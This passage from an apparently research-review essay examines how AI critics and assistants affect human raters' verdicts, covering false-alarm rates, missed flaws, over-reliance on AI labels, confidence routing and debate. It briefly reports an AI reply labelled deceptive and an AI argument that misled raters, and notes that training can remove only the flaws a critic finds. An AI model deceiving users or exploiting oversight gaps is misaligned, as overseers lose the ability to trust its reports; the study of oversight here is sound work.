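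At the other extreme, if the critic flagged answers at random, the whole increase would come from showing reviewers the critiques. Reviewers might then have lowered some ratings because of convincing false alarms. The paper doesn't report how many answers the critic flagged. Having other contractors review the same flagged answers without the critiques would have separated the effect of showing critiques from the effect of selecting which answers to review.

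Choosing which answers people should recheck is useful in itself. McAleese and colleagues found that starting with the critiques their reward model scored highest raised the chance of catching a problem and reduced the number of invented problems. Still, the contractor judged that about three-quarters of the flagged answers had no substantial problem.

### When most flags are wrong

That share gets worse as flaws become rarer. Suppose a critic reviews 10,000 answers, of which 100 have a severe flaw. As in the earlier example about programs, it flags 80% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones.

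| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound answers | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

The critic greatly reduces the work of finding flawed answers, even though only 7.5% of its flags are correct. People have to check 1,070 flagged answers to find 80 flawed ones. Without the critic, they would have to check about 8,000 answers at random, even if they recognized every flaw they saw.

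The critic adds labour if nobody would otherwise have searched for these flaws, as when raters spend a few minutes choosing between two answers. Trębacz and colleagues' formula for the value of a comment can show whether the extra work is worthwhile. If checking a flag takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten, checking these flags is worthwhile only if catching a flaw saves more than about three hours. Catching a dangerous drug dose easily meets that threshold, but catching a minor bug may not.

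Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags much more than finding more flaws does. If a critic found all 100 flawed answers with the same false-alarm rate, only 9.2% of its flags would be correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violence, gives the general rule. When one case in a hundred is positive, at least half of the flags are correct only if positive cases are at least 99 times as likely to be flagged as negative ones. In the example, flawed answers are eight times as likely to be flagged as the others. With recall still at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8% for half of the flags to be correct.

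Kim and colleagues measured how well real systems check citations, a related task. Their test has 2,526 references, some correct and others fabricated or wrong in some detail. The last column below applies the measured error rates to a collection in which 2% of citations are faulty, a rate the researchers consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | Faulty citations flagged | Correct citations flagged | Flags that would be right |
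|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 1 in 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 1 in 10 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 1 in 25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1 in 39 |

DeepSeek found nearly twice as many faulty citations as Gemini, but a person would have to check more than six times as many flags for each faulty citation it found. Access to databases didn't prevent false alarms. GPT-5.1 tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it, although real papers are often missing from individual databases.

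Having a rule-based program settle the clear cases and pass only the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked better. Together they flagged 99.0% of the faulty citations and 3.7% of the correct ones, so about one in three flagged citations would be faulty. The researchers treat these figures as a best case because they developed the program alongside the test.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common a flaw is. The critic in the example flags 10.7% of answers when only 1% are flawed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a standard correction:

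true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.107 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 1%. But a developer who believed the false-alarm rate was 9% instead of 10% would get 2.4%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates how often a model fails by using a small sample labelled by both experts and an AI judge to correct for the judge's errors on a much larger sample. The expert-checked sample has to be recent and similar to the answers being judged, because a judge's error rate can change. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on newer papers.

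### Flaws that the critic never reports

Long documents also make it harder to spot the objections that matter. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 real research papers of up to 20 pages and tested 12 AI reviewers on them. On 15 astrophysics papers without planted errors, their own system, Skepthical, still raised 106 objections, about seven per paper. A panel of AI judges and automatic checks found only three clearly false. The fact that a critic has objected to a long report is therefore weak evidence that the report has a severe flaw, and a rater who reads only the first few objections may miss the one that matters.

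The best reviewers found 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Reviewers generally did better on blatant errors than on subtle ones, but they still missed many of the blatant ones. On average, they caught 24% of the blatant citation errors in astrophysics, such as reversing a cited paper's conclusion, and 52% of those in machine learning. These averages exclude two small, specialized models that found almost nothing. Severe errors can also be subtle, such as one wrong digit that changes a dose.

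When Skepthical's specialized checks missed a citation or numerical error, it was mainly because the system had never selected the claim for checking. A rater reading its review cannot tell which claims passed a check and which the system never examined.

In the earlier example, the critic didn't flag 8,930 answers, 20 of which are flawed. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee, but testing clean reviews takes a lot of work. People would have to check about 1,240 unflagged answers to have a 95% chance of coming across even one of the 20.

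A second critic would be cheaper, but it may miss the same flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one AI judge was confidently wrong in 84 cases, and the median verdict of three language models repeated its mistake in 73 of them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable.

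Critics that work differently can still complement each other. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors and the coding agent Claude Code found 91%. Their successes overlapped no more than chance would predict, so only about 2% of such errors would get past both. But a developer who checks every flag from either critic also has to deal with the false alarms from both.

Flaws that no critic reports are especially worrying in training. If training removed every flaw that the critic in the example can find, the critic would report no more real flaws. The problem would seem to be gone, but 20 answers in every 10,000 would still be severely flawed.

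## Whether critiques make human verdicts more accurate

Critiques can help a rater find more faults without making the rater's verdict more accurate. To test accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers, so that they can count correct verdicts instead of reported faults.

### Choosing the program that works

McAleese and colleagues measured whether critiques make human verdicts more accurate on programming competition problems, where a set of tests shows whether a program is correct. They had ChatGPT attempt hard problems many times, then paired a program that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors, who couldn't run the code, had twenty minutes to pick the program that passed, either unaided or with an AI critique of each program.

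Contractors who saw the critiques were slightly more accurate, but the difference could have been due to chance. Contractors had plenty of room to improve, since contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder.

The researchers suspected that too little computation had gone into the critiques. ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. If ChatGPT solves a problem once in fifty tries, a critic of similar ability that reads a failing program once may understand the problem no better than ChatGPT did in its 49 failed tries. McAleese and colleagues didn't seriously test whether more computation would fix this, and used an early critic without the search step they later added to CriticGPT.

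The ban on running code may also have made the critiques less useful. The best evidence of a bug is an input that makes the program fail, but the contractors could check such an input only by tracing the program by hand. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence about critiques that raters can check easily.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Google DeepMind ran a larger test on fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's assistant had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

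The AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotes, explains what they show and gives a label. The researchers ran it fifty times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and used the most common label. They treated the share of results with that label as the AI's confidence.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of unaided people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
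| AI, with unaided people deciding its low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw search evidence deciding those cases | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but better on the sentences where it was unsure. Its confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority of unaided people 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide these cases raised overall accuracy by

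280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

With search evidence, the majority was right on 84.5% of these sentences, which raised the gain to 3.5 points. Both gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gains.

### Why evidence helped and labels misled

Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of the AI's output helped people. They gave nine groups different kinds of help and compared them with an unaided group. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences.

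| What raters saw | All sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and labels | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. It indicates severe over-reliance, meaning that raters accepted the AI's wrong judgments when they would have done better alone. Raters who saw the reasoning and labels became much more accurate where the AI was right, but their losses where it was wrong cancelled most of that gain. Quotes and search results helped where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong.

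A label gives raters a conclusion, and the reasoning makes it look well supported, so they can easily accept it without checking. With quotes alone, they have to draw the conclusion themselves. The quotes may also be accurate even when the AI's conclusion is wrong. Suppose a sentence says that a museum opened in 1987, and the AI finds a page stating that the museum "was founded in 1985 and opened two years later". If the AI relies only on the first date and labels the sentence inaccurate, a rater who reads the quote can still see that the sentence is correct.

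Raters over-relied on the AI's label and reasoning even when they could see that its confidence was low and had been warned that it could be wrong. They also over-relied when they saw only the label and the confidence. When they saw the label alone, the drop in accuracy was smaller and could have been due to chance. Offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay for 80% accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance.

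Unfiltered search results made no difference to accuracy, so the AI's selection of relevant quotes seems to have mattered. One group saw two complete AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but their accuracy was the lowest of any group, at 64.9%. They had twice as much to read as any other group and may have ignored much of it.

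### How practice changed the results

The benefit of evidence faded as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individuals working without help were 82.7% accurate on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. When experienced raters decided the AI's uncertain cases, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence.

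This makes the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% less convincing. The 89.3% came from the first round, and the 91.3% from a later trial open to people who had already taken part. Individuals in that trial got 75.1% of the uncertain sentences right with evidence, barely more than the 74.1% that practised people later got right without it. Much of the two-point rise may therefore have come from practice. The rise from 67.3% to 73.3% is better evidence because it compares separate groups in the same round.

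### Accuracy where the AI is wrong

Shi, Christ and colleagues covered many more kinds of judgment in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). Their 3,957 items included factual questions, possibly deceptive messages from AI systems and possibly unsafe plans for household robots. They collected judgments from 416 raters and used the most common answer among three raters for each item.

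Unaided people were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. They often made different mistakes. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and the AI was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when either gave it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

The researchers then gave raters two kinds of help other than critiques. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three candidate answers in random order, with short reasons but without stating its confidence. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into subtasks and filled in many of the answers. With candidate answers, raters' overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%.

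That average hides two large changes in opposite directions. Raters' overall accuracy is

P(AI right) × q₁ + P(AI wrong) × q₀

where q₁ is their accuracy on items the AI gets right and q₀ is their accuracy on items it gets wrong. The figures for candidate answers are:

- Without help: 0.653 × 76.2% + 0.347 × 36.7% = 62.5%
- With help: 0.653 × 83.5% + 0.347 × 20.6% = 61.7%

Raters agreed with the AI more often when it was right, but they corrected far fewer of its mistakes. An ideal selector choosing between the AI's answers and the assisted raters' answers would therefore score about 72.4%, down from 78.0%.

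Overall accuracy can rise even when raters get worse at catching the AI's mistakes. With subtasks, overall accuracy increased from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the help had worked. If the developer then trained a model on these raters' labels, the labels would correct fewer of the AI's mistakes than labels from unaided raters would.

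In one case, an AI system answered a question about eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, it replied that it had no information. The reference label was "deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's suggestions included the correct answer, but they also included an argument that the second reply was truthful, which two of the three assisted raters accepted. Raters generally made poor use of the alternative suggestions. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed candidate picked the correct one.

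Help can also make raters worse at judging unsafe plans. Raters who saw candidate answers correctly judged 81.2% of detailed unsafe plans for household robots, while unaided raters correctly judged 89.7%. The aided raters did better on the safe plans.

These comparisons are observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record showing that they assigned raters at random. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways. The models that helped raters also couldn't search the web, while the models used for comparison could on two of the eight datasets. On one of those two, a set of 300 search questions called FACTS, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with candidate answers, a loss of about 79 questions. The net loss across the whole study was about 32 questions, because accuracy was about 1.3 points higher on the other seven datasets combined.

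But FACTS doesn't explain the loss of corrections. Raters given candidate answers corrected about 220 fewer of Sonnet's mistakes across the study, and Sonnet got only about 60 of the 300 FACTS questions wrong.

### When help improves a verdict

The fact-checking figures show why the same help can look useful in one study and harmful in another. The table uses the two groups' accuracy in Jain and colleagues' experiment to estimate how accurate they would be on sets of sentences where the AI is right more often or less often. It assumes that a rater's accuracy depends only on whether the AI is right, which is unlikely to be exactly true for easier sentences.

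| AI's accuracy | Rater with evidence | Rater with evidence, reasoning and labels | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73.2% | 69.6% | 60% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 75.8% | 75% |
| 90% | 77.8% | 81.9% | 90% |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and labels works better than showing them the evidence alone once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI does better without the rater. On these figures, showing its labels to a single rater could be the best choice only when the AI's accuracy is between about 74% and 76%.

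*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI usually did better than either alone only if the people were better than the AI to begin with. In the paper's own experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Talking to a now-obsolete OpenAI model raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time.

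Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a model had outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. They found that on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy becomes less useful as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

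Sending a model's uncertain cases to people helps only if people are more accurate on those cases than the model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 mini was right 37.7% of the time on the questions where it was least confident, while unaided people were right only 28.4% of the time. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. Across the full test set, routing questions by the model's confidence improved accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points over the model alone.

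For routing by confidence to help, confidence also has to be lower on wrong answers. In Shi and colleagues' study, when one correct answer was paired with one incorrect answer, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the correct one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help, the best routing rule for each averaged 0.3 points below using only the people or only the AI, whichever was more accurate. Confident mistakes are a particular problem, because routing by confidence never sends them to a person.

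Showing people both sides of an argument sometimes makes their verdicts more accurate. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who first read arguments for both answers were more accurate on questions the model got wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debates between AIs made people 6.9% more accurate about COVID-19 claims, while one-sided AI advice made them 1.3% less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. However, DeepMind's long, single-round debate didn't help.

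A critique gives only the case against an answer, so it is more like one-sided advice than a debate. But it can contain evidence, such as a quoted source or a failing test, and evidence is what helped DeepMind's raters. These results are therefore compatible with Saunders and colleagues' finding that raters caught more planted flaws with critiques. Their raters had the source text, so a critique directed them to something they could verify. They might do much worse if they couldn't check the critique.

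### What a critique should show and withhold

These results suggest that a critique should show the relevant passage and evidence that the rater can check, but not an overall verdict, a score or the critic's confidence. It should also show any evidence the critic has found in the answer's favour.

Even when a critique states no conclusion, quoting a sentence suggests that something is wrong with it. To be more neutral, the critic could show the sentence and its source and ask the reader whether the two agree. It could also include some sentences it considers sound, so that readers don't assume every quoted sentence has a fault. None of the studies above tested critiques in this form, and neutral wording could make a real fault harder to understand.

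Showing reviewers a critic's findings can change their verdicts considerably. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people reviewed AI-generated video advertisements for errors. With an AI's findings on screen, a majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Without the findings, reviewers marked it as wrong in an average of 26% of the same scenes. These percentages don't show which marks were correct, so reviewers may have noticed more real errors or accepted more false alarms with the findings on screen. Part of the difference may also come from comparing a majority with an average.

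Showing all raters the same critique can make their mistakes more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a scientific paper after reading one AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish an effect, but the risk matters because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most raters share.

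Shi and colleagues suggest testing a procedure in which raters record a verdict before they see the critique and revise it afterwards. This takes longer, but it preserves an independent judgment and lets the developer measure how often a critique turns a right verdict into a wrong one.

Rejecting a critique should take no more effort than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. A form that asks raters to explain only their disagreements with the critic could have the same effect. The choice of raters also matters, since people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Bonuses had no consistent effect.

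### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would use long answers in which experts had already identified severe faults, along with answers they had judged sound. The faults should include naturally occurring ones that ordinary raters tend to miss. Researchers would randomly assign raters to judge the answers without help, with evidence alone or with full critiques, and give each group the same amount of time. They would also record the critic's own verdicts to see whether the raters improved on them.

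*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses part of this design. It compares labels from a weaker judge shown only a problem and a proposed answer with labels from one also shown a critic's response. This tests whether the critic improves the labels that would serve as training rewards, which is also the right question to ask about human raters.

The main results should be how often raters pick the better answer and how often they recognize a severe fault. The researchers should report these separately for cases where the critic is right, where it raises a false alarm and where it misses a fault, because a single average could hide the errors that bad critiques cause. A false alarm can make a rater reject a sound answer, and a critique that lists only nitpicks can make a rater think that a dangerous answer has no serious problem.

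Measuring over-reliance requires many cases in which the critic is wrong. Each group needs about 380 independent verdicts on such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. If the critic is wrong one time in ten, a random sample would need about 3,800 verdicts per group. Researchers could instead include extra cases where the critic is wrong, then use the formula above to calculate overall accuracy at the critic's normal error rate.

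The experiment should also continue for several weeks, because DeepMind's raters stopped benefiting from evidence as they improved. Finally, the researchers should train a separate model on each group's labels and have experts compare the models' answers to new questions. A set of labels could be more accurate on average and still produce a worse model if its remaining errors all favour the same kind of bad answer.
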